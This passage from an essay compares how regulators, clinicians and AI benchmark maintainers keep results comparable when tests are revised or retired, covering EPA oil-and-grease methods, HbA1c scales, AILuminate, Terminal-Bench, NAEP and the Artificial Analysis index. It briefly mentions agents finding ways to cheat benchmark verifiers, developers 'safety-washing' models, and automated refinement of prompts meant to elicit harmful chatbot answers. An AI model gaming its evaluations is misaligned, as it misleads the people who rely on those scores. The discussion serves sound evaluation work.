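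The main reason for the refusal was that D7575 and the hexane method define different quantities, not that D7575 was a poor method. A discharger could therefore move in or out of compliance just by switching methods. Their results on the 13 types of wastewater were generally very close but not statistically comparable, and nobody knew how they would compare on the many other types. D7575 also had a narrower range than the hexane method, which works up to 1,000 mg/L, and did not suit samples with a lot of metal particles.

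EPA had approved hexane even though it was not statistically comparable with Freon either. The agency had tested hexane on far more types of wastewater than D7575, and laboratories using hexane still weighed the residue, whereas D7575 replaced the weighing as well as the solvent. But I suspect necessity mattered more than these differences. Laboratories were about to run out of Freon, so the old test could not continue. In 2013 they could keep using hexane, so EPA could wait for better evidence.

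EPA was uneasy with this reasoning. If no new method for oil and grease can measure quite the same thing as the old one, a strict regulator would reject every new method. The agency wrote that such a rule "leaves little room for technology improvements". It considered approving D7575 if each discharger first showed that the two methods agreed on its own wastewater. State officials replied that reviewing the data would be a huge burden, and that many public sewage works lacked the staff and expertise to produce it.

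EPA settled on case-by-case approval. A discharger could apply to an EPA regional office with side-by-side results from its own site, and the agency hoped that enough applications would eventually provide the data for a national decision. The old limits kept their meaning, but anyone who wanted to use the cleaner method had to pay for the comparison.

### Keeping the numbers from a diabetes trial

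HbA1c is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, with glucose attached at one place. More of it forms when blood glucose is higher. Red blood cells last about 106 days, so the share of haemoglobin in this form reflects average glucose over the past few weeks and months. In 1993 the nine-year Diabetes Control and Complications Trial showed that patients' risk of complications was closely related to their HbA1c.

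Doctors could not easily apply the finding, because a patient's result depended on the laboratory. English and Lenters-Westra, in *HbA1c method performance*, put the variation between laboratories at that time above 20%. Specialists decided to make all laboratories' results match the trial's. According to *Background*, by NGSP, the organisation that runs the resulting programme, they chose the trial's method as an "interim reference method", which they could do quickly because a follow-up study was still using the equipment. NGSP began work in 1996.

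The trial's method sorted types of haemoglobin by electric charge and was known to count some other substances as HbA1c. A working group of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) defined exactly which molecule to count, prepared pure samples of it and developed more specific reference methods. These methods gave results 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than the trial's method did.

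The IFCC numbers were closer to the true amount of HbA1c, but the trial's numbers were the ones that doctors could connect with patients' health. A result of 7% on the trial's scale would have become 5.3%, which a patient might have mistaken for a dramatic improvement. In 2007 the IFCC avoided the confusion by changing the units. It recommended reporting millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin (mmol/mol), which gives numbers too large to mistake for the old percentages. NGSP's *International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) Standardization of HbA1c* gives the equation that connects the two scales:

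$$\text{NGSP} = 0.09148 \times \text{IFCC} + 2.152$$

An IFCC result of 53 mmol/mol converts to an NGSP result of 7.0%, since $0.09148 \times 53 + 2.152 \approx 7.0$. The published equation for the other direction, $\text{IFCC} = 10.93 \times \text{NGSP} - 23.50$, converts 7% back to 53 mmol/mol.

Japan and Sweden had standardised on other methods, each with its own equation. A blood sample that measures 7.0% on the American scale measures 6.6% on the Japanese scale and 6.1% on the Swedish one. A target of "below 7%" would have been looser in Sweden than in the United States, even if every laboratory in both countries had measured perfectly. In 2010 Japan began adding 0.4 points to its values to report them on the American scale as well, and since April 2014 its clinics have used only that scale.

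One equation is enough to convert between the two scales because, as English and Lenters-Westra explain, the trial's method overcounts by a steady amount. In the published equation, the gap between the scales is roughly steady, at 1.9 percentage points for an NGSP reading of 5% and 1.5 for a reading of 9%. With oil and grease, however, the error depends on what each factory puts in the water.

Every year a reference laboratory makes eight pools of donated blood, which scientists use to check whether the equation still holds. They use blood because, as NGSP reports, processing can make prepared materials behave differently from patients' samples. In the same way, two solvents could agree in the 1997 water study and disagree on real waste. Freezing blood can also affect results. In a 2014 study of seven small HbA1c instruments, three that had been calibrated with frozen blood read too low on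 fresh blood.

The major manufacturers now calibrate their instruments to the IFCC reference and use the equation to produce the familiar percentages, so the trial's scale is still in use even though its equipment is not. English and Lenters-Westra report that variation between laboratories has fallen to about 3.5%. They still regard the percentages as a relic and call Japan's decision to report only American-scale values a scientific "step back". But doctors had good reason to keep a scale with a known bias, because years of evidence about patients' health had been reported on it.

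### A limit belongs to the test it was written for

Suppose a factory's permit allows 30 mg/L of oil and grease, measured with Freon, and its wastewater behaves like EPA's first example. With hexane the factory measures 23 mg/L and passes, but with Freon it would have measured about 39 and failed. The limit depends on the solvent as well as the number, so a regulator that switches to hexane and keeps the 30 relaxes the limit for this factory without deciding to. The same switch may tighten the limit elsewhere.

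EPA left the comparison to dischargers who were worried about failing, a weakness that would matter at least as much for AI. A factory whose readings went up under hexane had good reason to pay for 42 analyses and ask for an adjustment, while one whose readings went down had good reason not to mention it. Corrections requested by the companies being tested will mostly favour those companies. If an AI safety limit is based on a benchmark that later changes, the same will happen unless somebody other than the developers decides which models to run on both versions.

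The comparison also has to happen while both tests still exist. EPA warned dischargers that they might be unable to show any difference once stocks of Freon ran out. The diabetes specialists were lucky that a follow-up study had kept the trial's equipment running. For a benchmark, this means running models on both versions before the maintainers withdraw the old one, and keeping the full transcripts so that others can score them again.

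One conversion can work for every model only if the two versions of a benchmark differ by about the same amount for each model. The equivalent condition held for HbA1c but not for oil and grease. The agent benchmark with the faulty check looks more like oil and grease, because correcting the check lowered some agents' success rates more than others'. If a safety limit had been set at 70% on the faulty version, subtracting the average drop would have made the new limit too high for some agents and too low for others. The regulator would have had to convert the limit separately for each agent or set a new limit for the corrected version.

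## The case for retiring old benchmarks

RealToxicityPrompts tests how readily a language model produces toxic text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), yet it stayed in wide use beyond 2024. People who want old benchmarks retired think outdated tests will keep staying in use unless someone is responsible for withdrawing them.

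People who favor retiring old benchmarks worry mostly about how the scores are used. A regulator or a company choosing a chatbot sees a score from a familiar benchmark and acts on it. If the score is no longer informative about the model, they would have been better off without it, because they would have looked for other evidence. San Joaquin and colleagues warn that an outdated test can make models look more capable than they are, hide what they can do, or help a developer with "safety-washing", which means making a model seem safer than it is.

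When EPA replaced Freon, it was trying to protect permit limits that were still meaningful. The argument for retiring an old benchmark is that its scores may already have lost their meaning, even though the test hasn't changed, so interrupting the record of scores does much less harm.

### Seven reasons to withdraw a test

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven signs that a benchmark may be due for retirement. Three of them are saturation, contamination and semantic drift. Their examples of saturated tests include GSM8K and MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The other four are:

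- Statistical bias: the mix of items rewards a shortcut. If nearly all the samples in a test of anomaly detection are normal, a model that never reports an anomaly will score well.
- Annotation errors: too many reference answers or questions are wrong. A review of MMLU found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, and put the rate for the whole test at about 6.5%.
- Task obsolescence: the task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it. BIG-bench, a collection of many small tasks, gives making words from a set of letters as much weight as reasoning about causes.
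- Invalidated assumptions: the test simplifies the world in a way that no longer makes sense. One popular test hides a single fact in a long document and asks the model to find it, but real applications typically need several facts and some reasoning about them.

They set no numerical cut-offs. They want the criteria to work like case law, with precedents and experience gradually settling which tests should go.

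How much of a benchmark to retire depends on what is wrong with it. Maintainers can often deal with bias or contamination by rebalancing the items or removing the leaked ones, which San Joaquin and colleagues count as partial deprecation. If the tasks are obsolete or the assumptions behind them no longer hold, maintainers usually need to withdraw the whole benchmark, because correcting the answers wouldn't make the questions useful. Annotation errors can justify either partial or full deprecation, depending on how many there are.

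Maintainers can make these decisions more precisely if they have each model's response to each test item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that such records can show which items have degraded and which are still informative. It introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. With such records, maintainers may find they need to retire only part of a test.

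### How a withdrawal would work

San Joaquin and colleagues divide the process into three phases: assessment, reporting and notification. They illustrate it with an imaginary case in which a university group has built a test of whether models can help someone synthesise controlled chemicals, and a government safety institute keeps track of the test.

During assessment, the group or the institute decides whether the test still works by following its scores over time, reading published criticism and asking users for their views. If the institute leads the assessment, it should consult the group, involve a board of independent experts, and offer an appeals process with a named contact and a timetable.

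Reporting means publishing a document that gives the affected version, the reasons and evidence for withdrawing it, the withdrawal date and any replacement. The document also explains how to interpret past results and how researchers or legal investigators can get permission to keep using the test.

Notification is meant to stop people from using a withdrawn benchmark by accident. The notice should appear where the benchmark was first published, and catalogues should mark the benchmark as withdrawn, much as journals mark retracted papers. Users who rely on it for important decisions should be notified directly.

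The example could end in several ways. If the university group ran out of money months ago and nobody answers the institute's request, the institute withdraws the test itself after a set period. If the institute considers the matter urgent, it acts first and tells the group afterwards. The group might then appeal and add new compounds and data sources, and the institute would direct users to the improved version.

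For tracking trends, the most important part of the report is its instructions on past results. San Joaquin and colleagues include two sample reports, which combine real faults with fictional decisions. One covers SWE-bench, a test of software repair from which reviewers had filtered out 68.3% of the samples they examined. Under that report, the old results are invalid for comparison and users should switch to SWE-bench Verified. The other covers SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version in which the listed faults affected at most about a fifth of the problems. Under that one, users should exclude the bad problems and recalculate the old scores. Retiring a benchmark therefore doesn't have to make past results unusable, provided that enough of the test was sound and somebody kept the results for each problem.

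### Why developers and authors keep old tests

AI companies have little reason to retire a benchmark on which their models look good. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that changing tests disrupts leaderboards, undermines claims a company has already made, and complicates its publicity. A benchmark's developers may also resist retiring it, to protect their earlier work, software and reputations. Some tests stay in use because they are associated with a famous result, as the image-recognition test ImageNet is with the model AlexNet. No regulator requires anyone to check whether a benchmark still works.

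A developer can also have a selfish reason to retire a benchmark, such as when its newest model scores worse on it than a rival's. San Joaquin and colleagues mostly discuss the motive to keep tests, but the published evidence and appeals they demand would help against both motives.

Even specialists in benchmark quality have paid little attention to retirement. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues describe it as the last of five stages in a benchmark's life, when maintainers tell users, archive the data and code, and mark the test as retired. They scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria but left out retirement, because they could not assess it while the tests were still active. They could have checked whether each benchmark had a retirement plan, which San Joaquin and colleagues want authors to write when they create the test.

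San Joaquin and colleagues also want public bodies to keep official lists of retired benchmarks. They propose that the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the AI Act, review the tests developers commonly use for safety-critical subjects such as biology. The office would publish a report on each test it retired and notify national authorities. Developers who sell models in the EU would then have to update their published documents by a deadline.

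EPA lists the methods that a factory may use, whereas a list of retired tests leaves developers free to choose anything that isn't on it, including a weak new test that nobody has examined. The AI Office would have to keep adding poor benchmarks to its list as they appear, while EPA can decline to approve a poor method. But a list of approved benchmarks would require more agreement about what makes a good test than AI researchers have yet reached.

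The proposed penalty also seems too broad. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that banning models from the market because their developers tested them on retired benchmarks would speed up retirement. But running an old test does not make a model more dangerous. A regulator could get most of the benefit by refusing to accept the old score as evidence of safety.

### The AILuminate rule on obsolete results

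The AILuminate safety benchmark already has a retirement rule. It was developed by MLCommons, a non-profit association with companies and academics on its board. The benchmark tests chatbots with prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and self-harm, and grades each system on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) requires anyone who publishes a result to give the version number and prominently declare that results from withdrawn versions are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". People may produce new results with a withdrawn version only for internal development or for scientific papers that also report the newest version. MLCommons can respond to violations with a public correction or restrict the use of its trademarks. It can also ban a system from the benchmark permanently, even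 for an accidental violation.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also restrict comparisons to official results from the same version and language. If a chatbot gets "Very Good" on one version and "Excellent" on the next, its developer is not allowed to advertise the difference as an improvement. Anyone who quotes a grade must say when they retrieved it.

The strictness makes sense for a test of behaviour, where an outdated good grade gives false reassurance. MLCommons keeps the official prompts hidden and periodically refreshes them, but people who attack chatbots also change their methods. In a preliminary study connected with the benchmark, the company PRISM Eval used a program to refine prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A chatbot that responds safely to every prompt on a fixed list may still give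 harmful answers to slightly different ones.

The rule also treats all withdrawn versions alike, labelling them obsolete whether the prompts leaked or MLCommons only found a better way to calculate the grades. This loses some information, but a buyer with no technical training could hardly be expected to tell the two cases apart.

The exception for scientific papers lets researchers run the same chatbot on both the old and new versions. The chatbot then serves as the anchor needed to link them. However, MLCommons permits such papers without requiring them, so the versions may diverge without anyone measuring the difference.

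### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They drew most of their candidates from 61 reports that major developers published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. For each benchmark, they recorded its age, its size, how it was built and the scores of the five best models.

They then calculated a saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1. It compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance could produce:

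$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n^{\alpha}}+\frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

$$R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, written as fractions, and $n$ is the number of items. $SE_\Delta$ is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, roughly how much that difference typically varies by chance. $R$ is the difference divided by $SE_\Delta$. When the difference is much smaller than $SE_\Delta$, $R$ is close to 0 and the index $S$ is close to 1.

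The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much test size counts. In ordinary statistics, $\alpha$ would be 1, so 400 items would count as 400. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5, which makes 400 items count as 20, because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen to several hundred thousand items and the largest would otherwise have dominated.

With this setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. Using the full test sizes would lower every index, so 29 is towards the upper end of the counts that the same scores could produce.

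The count also includes tests with plenty of room for improvement. Although Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires scores near the ceiling, their index measures only how close together the scores are. They treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79% on it. They acknowledge that this is stagnation and that better models could make the test useful again.

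Older benchmarks were saturated more often, at 54.5% of those over five years old compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age had one of the most consistent effects in a model that considered all the benchmarks' properties together. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise for a familiar test, but acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. Older tests may also be easier because they were written for weaker models. Since many benchmarks are saturated within two years, a rule that retired every benchmark at five years would come too late for many of them.

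Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of items. If two tests have the same top scores, the larger one gets the lower index. Larger tests do measure small differences more precisely, so the advice to build them is sound, but the study is not independent evidence for it.

The comparison between public and private tests is weaker. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation, and they advise benchmark authors not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a different result on one of them would have changed the private group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points. The comparison also doesn't measure whether secrecy keeps scores valid, which is its main purpose. Models can bunch together near the top of a private test because they have all become good at the task, and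 their scores would still be valid.

The study's more direct evidence for retirement is that 40 of its 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as contamination, wrong answers or unstable test set-ups. Nearly all 60 were in regular use, so developers were evidently still reporting scores on tests with known faults.

### Why a formula should not retire a test by itself

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%. With the default setting, the 400 items count as 20:

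$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{0.0475+0.0651}{20}} \approx 0.075, \qquad R \approx 0.27, \qquad S \approx 0.93$$

An index of 0.93 is "very high". On a test of 20 questions, a two-point gap would be less than half a question, so it could easily be luck. If all 400 items count, the gap is eight questions:

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{0.0475+0.0651}{400}} \approx 0.017, \qquad R \approx 1.19, \qquad S \approx 0.24$$

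Changing only $\alpha$, with the same models, questions and answers, moves the index into the "low" band (0.01 to 0.3). A rule that retired benchmarks at 0.9 would retire this one under the default setting but not under the other.

The "low" label is misleading too. The gap between a model at 95% and one at 93% is only 1.19 standard errors, and the usual statistical standard requires about 1.96 before we can be confident that a gap isn't due to chance. The benchmark would need about 1,080 items to meet that standard.

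Math-500, a real benchmark in the study, behaves in the same way. The best model scored 99.2% on its 500 mathematics problems and the fifth-best scored 98.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Putting all 500 problems into the formula lowers the index to about 0.14, even though hardly anyone would call a test fresh when the fifth-best model gets 98% right.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much such choices matter. When they used full test sizes, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, about half of the benchmarks changed bands. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the default setting and full test sizes (1 would mean an identical order).

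The index is therefore a reasonable way to decide which benchmarks to review first, but a poor basis for withdrawing one. Reviewers can consider questions that the formula leaves out, such as whether the best score still leaves room for improvement and whether the test can distinguish between the models relevant to a particular decision. This fits the case-law approach of San Joaquin and colleagues. However, reviewers with discretion are open to pressure from developers who like the old test. Maintainers can limit that pressure by naming the reviewers and publishing the questions before they know which models will do well.

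### Tests that every good model passes

The main objection to retirement is that a saturated test can still detect when a model gets worse. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes capability tests, which measure what an agent can do, from regression tests, which check that it can still do what it used to. Agents should pass nearly 100% of a regression test, so a falling score suggests that something has broken. Once agents do well on a capability test, it can become a regression test.

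Statistics support this objection. Scores vary less near the ceiling, so a test that is useless for ranking good models can still be quite sensitive to a decline. Suppose a model's score on 400 items falls from 98% to 95%. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the fall is about 2.3 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as luck. A fall from 80% to 77% on the same test would be only about one standard error.

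That sensitivity helps only if the decline affects the tasks in the test. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes, including an instruction to be less wordy that made its code worse. At first, neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from changes to the instructions. Staff were also using different builds of the product, and one bug appeared only in stale sessions.

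The episode shows that passing a regression suite is weak evidence that nothing has got worse. It doesn't show that old tests are useless, because nothing indicates that saturation caused the failure. Anthropic responded by running a broader set of tests on each change to the instructions, which doesn't support having fewer tests.

Maintainers can retire a benchmark and still allow regression testing if they separate public claims from internal checks. AILuminate does this with an exception for internal development, under which a company can run a withdrawn version on each new model to look for a decline but cannot advertise a good result. San Joaquin and colleagues would stop most use of a retired test on current and future models, apart from authorised uses such as research. Their rule would be better with a similar exception, because a developer that has to stop using the old test loses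 an easy way to notice when a new model does worse.

Another objection is that saturation may be good news, since models that reach the ceiling of a valid test may have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues accept this, and regard saturation as a problem only when it hides differences that still matter. But evaluators can't tell which has happened from a ceiling score alone. A model that refuses all 500 prompts in a safety test may have learned to recognise harmful requests, or only prompts very like those. Evaluators need fresh prompts to find out, and after that the old score adds little, though a model that started failing the old prompts would still be a cause for concern.

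Tests of dangerous capability need different treatment. If every leading model passes a test of helping with a cyberattack, the test no longer ranks those models, but the result is still a warning about all of them. The same test may also still show which smaller models can help. San Joaquin and colleagues allow for such cases by recommending that each list of retired tests apply to a particular context. Maintainers could retire the test for comparisons of leading models and keep it for screening smaller ones.

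## The case for revising benchmarks while keeping a link to older versions

Some maintainers repair a benchmark whenever they find faults in it and carry its old scores over to the new version. They don't want to leave known mistakes in place, as freezing requires, or to end the record, as retirement does. But somebody has to redo part of the record every time the benchmark changes.

### Reuse, regrade, rerun

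Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, an essay by Ryan Marten, makes the most detailed proposal for revising an AI test. It argues that benchmarks are software and need the same upkeep. A typical task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, so nobody can tell at a glance whether it is correct. Many faults appear only when agents attempt the task and find a way to cheat, or a valid solution that the checks reject. These faults usually stay in place until models have saturated the sound tasks and everyone abandons the benchmark.

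According to Marten, benchmark builders are reluctant to point out flaws in their own work because they want AI companies to adopt their tests. Users want to compare models without keeping track of many versions. The proposal addresses the users' concern by applying Terminal-Bench's three-part version numbers to each task separately. Maintainers reuse old results after a patch too small to affect scores, regrade saved files after a minor change, and rerun agents only after a major change to the agents' environment. Regrading is enough only if the change is confined to the program that checks the agent's work (the verifier) and that program runs in a separate software environment. Otherwise the change could affect how the agent behaves.

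Suppose a new release of a 100-task benchmark leaves 85 tasks unchanged or merely patched, corrects the verifier for ten, and rebuilds the environment for five. The benchmark gets a new major version number because the largest change to any task determines the number. But for each model on the leaderboard, the maintainers rerun only the five rebuilt tasks and regrade the ten with corrected verifiers.

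Before a changed task goes into the benchmark, it has to pass several checks. An agent that follows the reference solution must get full marks, an agent that does nothing must get none, and an agent told to cheat must fail. When users find a new kind of fault, the maintainers add a check for it.

The great advantage of this system is that every model gets a new score on the new version, so the scores are directly comparable and nobody has to estimate a conversion between versions. However, regrading requires the files from earlier runs, and rerunning requires the old models. Companies eventually withdraw their models, and any major change after that leaves a permanent gap in those models' results. The system also relies on maintainers to judge which changes are too small to matter. They could test that judgement by rerunning just a few patched tasks on one model.

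Marten also wants maintainers to drop saturated tasks, which changes what a percentage means. If a model passes 80 of 100 tasks and the maintainers drop 20 that every leading model passes, its score becomes 60 out of 80, or 75%. The ranking of the leading models would stay the same, but a safety limit of 78% would need to be reset, because the same model would now fall below it.

### Replacing prompts in AILuminate

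Unlike Terminal-Bench's public tasks, AILuminate's official prompts are secret, which slows contamination. But prompts still become less informative as chatbots improve, and in April 2026 MLCommons described a system for replacing prompts one at a time. MLCommons cited BenchRisk, an independent framework for rating how well benchmarks avoid known problems. The median longevity score among the 26 benchmarks assessed with BenchRisk was 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75, but MLCommons still expects it to degrade.

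The new system retires each prompt based on its performance instead of a fixed calendar. MLCommons gives three examples of warning signs. A prompt may no longer separate safer chatbots from less safe ones, nearly all chatbots may respond to it safely, or the responses may correlate so closely with those to another prompt that it adds little information. MLCommons takes its measures from item response theory, a statistical method used for school and medical licensing exams. Item response theory estimates how difficult each question is and how well it distinguishes between test-takers.

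Replacements can come from reserve sets of prompts. After each change, MLCommons recalculates how well the whole set covers the 12 hazard categories, how difficulty is distributed and how varied the language is. If too few prompts about self-harm remain, or too few hard ones, MLCommons instructs the people writing the next batch to supply more. MLCommons was building the first parts of this system during 2026 and has promised a paper with the full selection criteria.

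Keeping prompts informative can conflict with keeping a steady spread of difficulty. Suppose every chatbot now responds safely to an easy prompt. If MLCommons replaces it with an equally easy one, every chatbot will probably pass that too, but a harder one may lower the score of a chatbot whose behaviour hasn't changed. Item response theory can resolve this by adjusting a chatbot's result for the difficulty of the prompts it received, provided the old and new sets have some prompts or chatbots in common.

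Buyers cannot yet use any such continuity, since MLCommons' publicity rules restrict comparisons to results from the same version.

### A fixed school test beside a revised one

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of American students, is the longest-running example of combining a steady record with an up-to-date test. It has a main test, which changes as teaching does, and a long-term trend test, which stays nearly fixed. *Report in Brief* (Campbell, 1996) explains that the main test covers "more contemporary educational objectives", while the trend test shows change over time. The two tests use different questions, so their results cannot be directly compared.

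NAEP therefore doesn't convert scores from one test to the other. It pays to run both, so it can keep one frozen and still revise the main test.

An episode in the 1980s shows why the trend test needs so much protection. NAEP's staff found that reading results for 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen sharply between 1984 and 1986. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports a slight improvement for 13-year-olds. NAEP's executive director called the abnormal result "a real mystery". It was apparently the first of its kind in the programme's 18-year history, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988).

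Officials doubted that reading had become so much worse in two years. They delayed the results while NAEP's staff and an Education Department study group looked for the cause. The report NAEP published in 1988 made no comparison with earlier years (Education Week, 1990).

Between the two years, the designers had, among other changes, reordered the questions and altered which other subjects appeared in the same booklets as the reading questions. A panel of experts concluded that changes in design and administration had caused the drop, perhaps by hurting the performance of poorer students. One member, Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, disagreed and argued that the declines were real (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*).

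The panel could not easily tell from the 1984 and 1986 results whether the students or the procedures explained the change, because both had changed. NAEP therefore agreed to test students again in 1988 to find out whether the 1986 results were genuine. Such a retest can separate the two explanations if similar groups of students take the test under the old and new procedures in the same year, because any difference between the groups beyond chance then comes from the procedures. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), the 257-page final technical report, came out four years after the 1986 test.

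NAEP's staff investigated because the drop looked implausible. They might not have investigated a false rise of the same size. People who run AI benchmarks have even more reason to worry, because they expect scores to rise quickly and may not question a gain caused by a looser time limit.

NAEP has since changed the trend test too, but more carefully. In 2004 it allowed accommodations for students with disabilities and English learners, and dropped science and writing from the test. That year it also ran a "bridge" assessment and compared the results with those of the modified test.

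The trend test has been easier to protect from redesign than from budget cuts. The Hill's *With student scores flailing, DOGE changes to national tests raise red flags* reports that 17-year-olds have not taken it since 2012. NAEP planned to test them in March 2020, but the pandemic closed schools. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the next attempt, and in March it cut almost the entire staff of the office that administers NAEP, according to Education Week (2025). K-12 Dive reported that NAEP's governing board also dropped the 2029 trend test that spring, leaving the next one scheduled for 2033. In May 2026 the board restored some of the tests it had cut, including state-level reading and mathematics for 12th graders in 2032.

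The younger age groups did take the trend test in 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. *Long-Term NAEP Shows Growth for 9-Year-Olds, More Disappointment for Teens* (Mahnken, 2026) reported that 9-year-olds had improved by an average of 4 points since 2022. Scores for 13-year-olds had not measurably changed since 2023. The 9-year-olds' reading scores were also higher than in 1971, a comparison that no newly designed test could have supported.

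AI evaluators could copy NAEP's two-track system, and running an old benchmark on a new model would cost much less than testing a national sample of schoolchildren. But a new model may have seen the old benchmark in training, whereas each group of nine-year-olds that NAEP tests is new to the questions.

### The revision that moved Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 a revision changed a prominent AI ranking within days of a model's release. Artificial Analysis, a private firm that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. On 23 October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 and ranked fourth (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

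Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of the index with version 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Kimi's gap to the leading model grew from 3 points to 12. According to *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026), Kimi fell to ninth place. One of the five places it lost may be due to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which entered the ranking at the top on 28 October.

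The table gives the weight of each component before and after the change, in per cent.

| Component | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15 | 15 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10 | 10 |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 10 | 5 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and false answers) | 15 | 15, new edition |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 10 | 10, replaced by HLE-Diamond |
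| CritPt (research physics) | 10 | 10, harder selection from a new edition |
| GDPval-AA (office tasks) | 10 | removed |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 10 | removed |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 5 | removed |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | – | 15 |

Only 35% of the new index comes from tests that Artificial Analysis carried over unchanged. New editions of old tests make up another 35%, and entirely new tests 30%.

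The leading score was 58 after the change and, judging by the three-point gap, about the same before it, so Kimi's fall doesn't simply reflect a harder test that lowered every score. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of the index on private questions or answers. Pearl presents this as an attempt to curb "benchmaxxing", which means preparing models with test questions available online. On that reading, Kimi's earlier score was inflated.

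The component scores only partly support this. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader when version 5 launched, beat Kimi by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, 16 on CritPt and at least 18 on FrontierCode. After weighting, these four tests account for at least 11 points of the 12-point gap between the two models. But almost 7 of those points come from HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, whose questions are public, so secret questions cannot be the whole explanation. Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who had been talking to Chinese AI companies and said they had not made mathematics and science a priority. That fits the Terminal-Bench-Science result, and would mean that Kimi fell partly because the new index gives more weight to subjects it was always worse at.

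Dropping easy questions can also widen the gap between two models' scores, even if nobody cheated. The harder version of CritPt contains 40 of the new edition's 70 problems. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 and Kimi scored 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models also solved all 30 easier problems, they would be about 15 points apart on the full 70.

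Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index re-scored only the newest models, according to Globaia, an organisation that publishes charts of AI progress. Globaia's chart of the best models starts in 2023, so in November it switched to an index from Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis listed 709 models in October, and rerunning all of them would have been expensive even if they were still available. Regrading is much easier. In September Artificial Analysis regraded SciCode results after finding that a 60-second time limit was failing correct but slow programs. In November it improved the marking of the new CritPt and regraded every model tested on it.

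Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, on the same day as version 5 for people who want a long record. The firm says the index uses item response theory to place models "released years apart" on one scale. Having two measures is similar to NAEP's two tracks, except that the Progress Index estimates its scale from test results instead of keeping one test fixed.

The two indexes can give quite different impressions of the same model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that on the Progress Index, Kimi reached a level previously associated with an American proprietary model within 93 days. On the Intelligence Index, it still trailed the best models by 11 or 12 points. These findings are compatible because the first measures a delay and the second a difference in score. But a commentator could cite only one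 of them to play the gap up or down.

### Who gets to change the test

When Artificial Analysis launched version 5, six models led at least one of its nine tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0. Whoever sets the weights therefore strongly influences which model comes first. Companies care about the result; according to Pearl, Google mentioned Gemini 4 Carbon's first place in the second sentence of its announcement.

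Pearl points out that Artificial Analysis is neither a standards body nor an academic institution. It also works with companies it ranks. In November, according to its own site, it partnered with Google DeepMind to launch a new DeepMind benchmark. An observer could easily suspect that the firm had changed its index to push a Chinese newcomer down the ranking.

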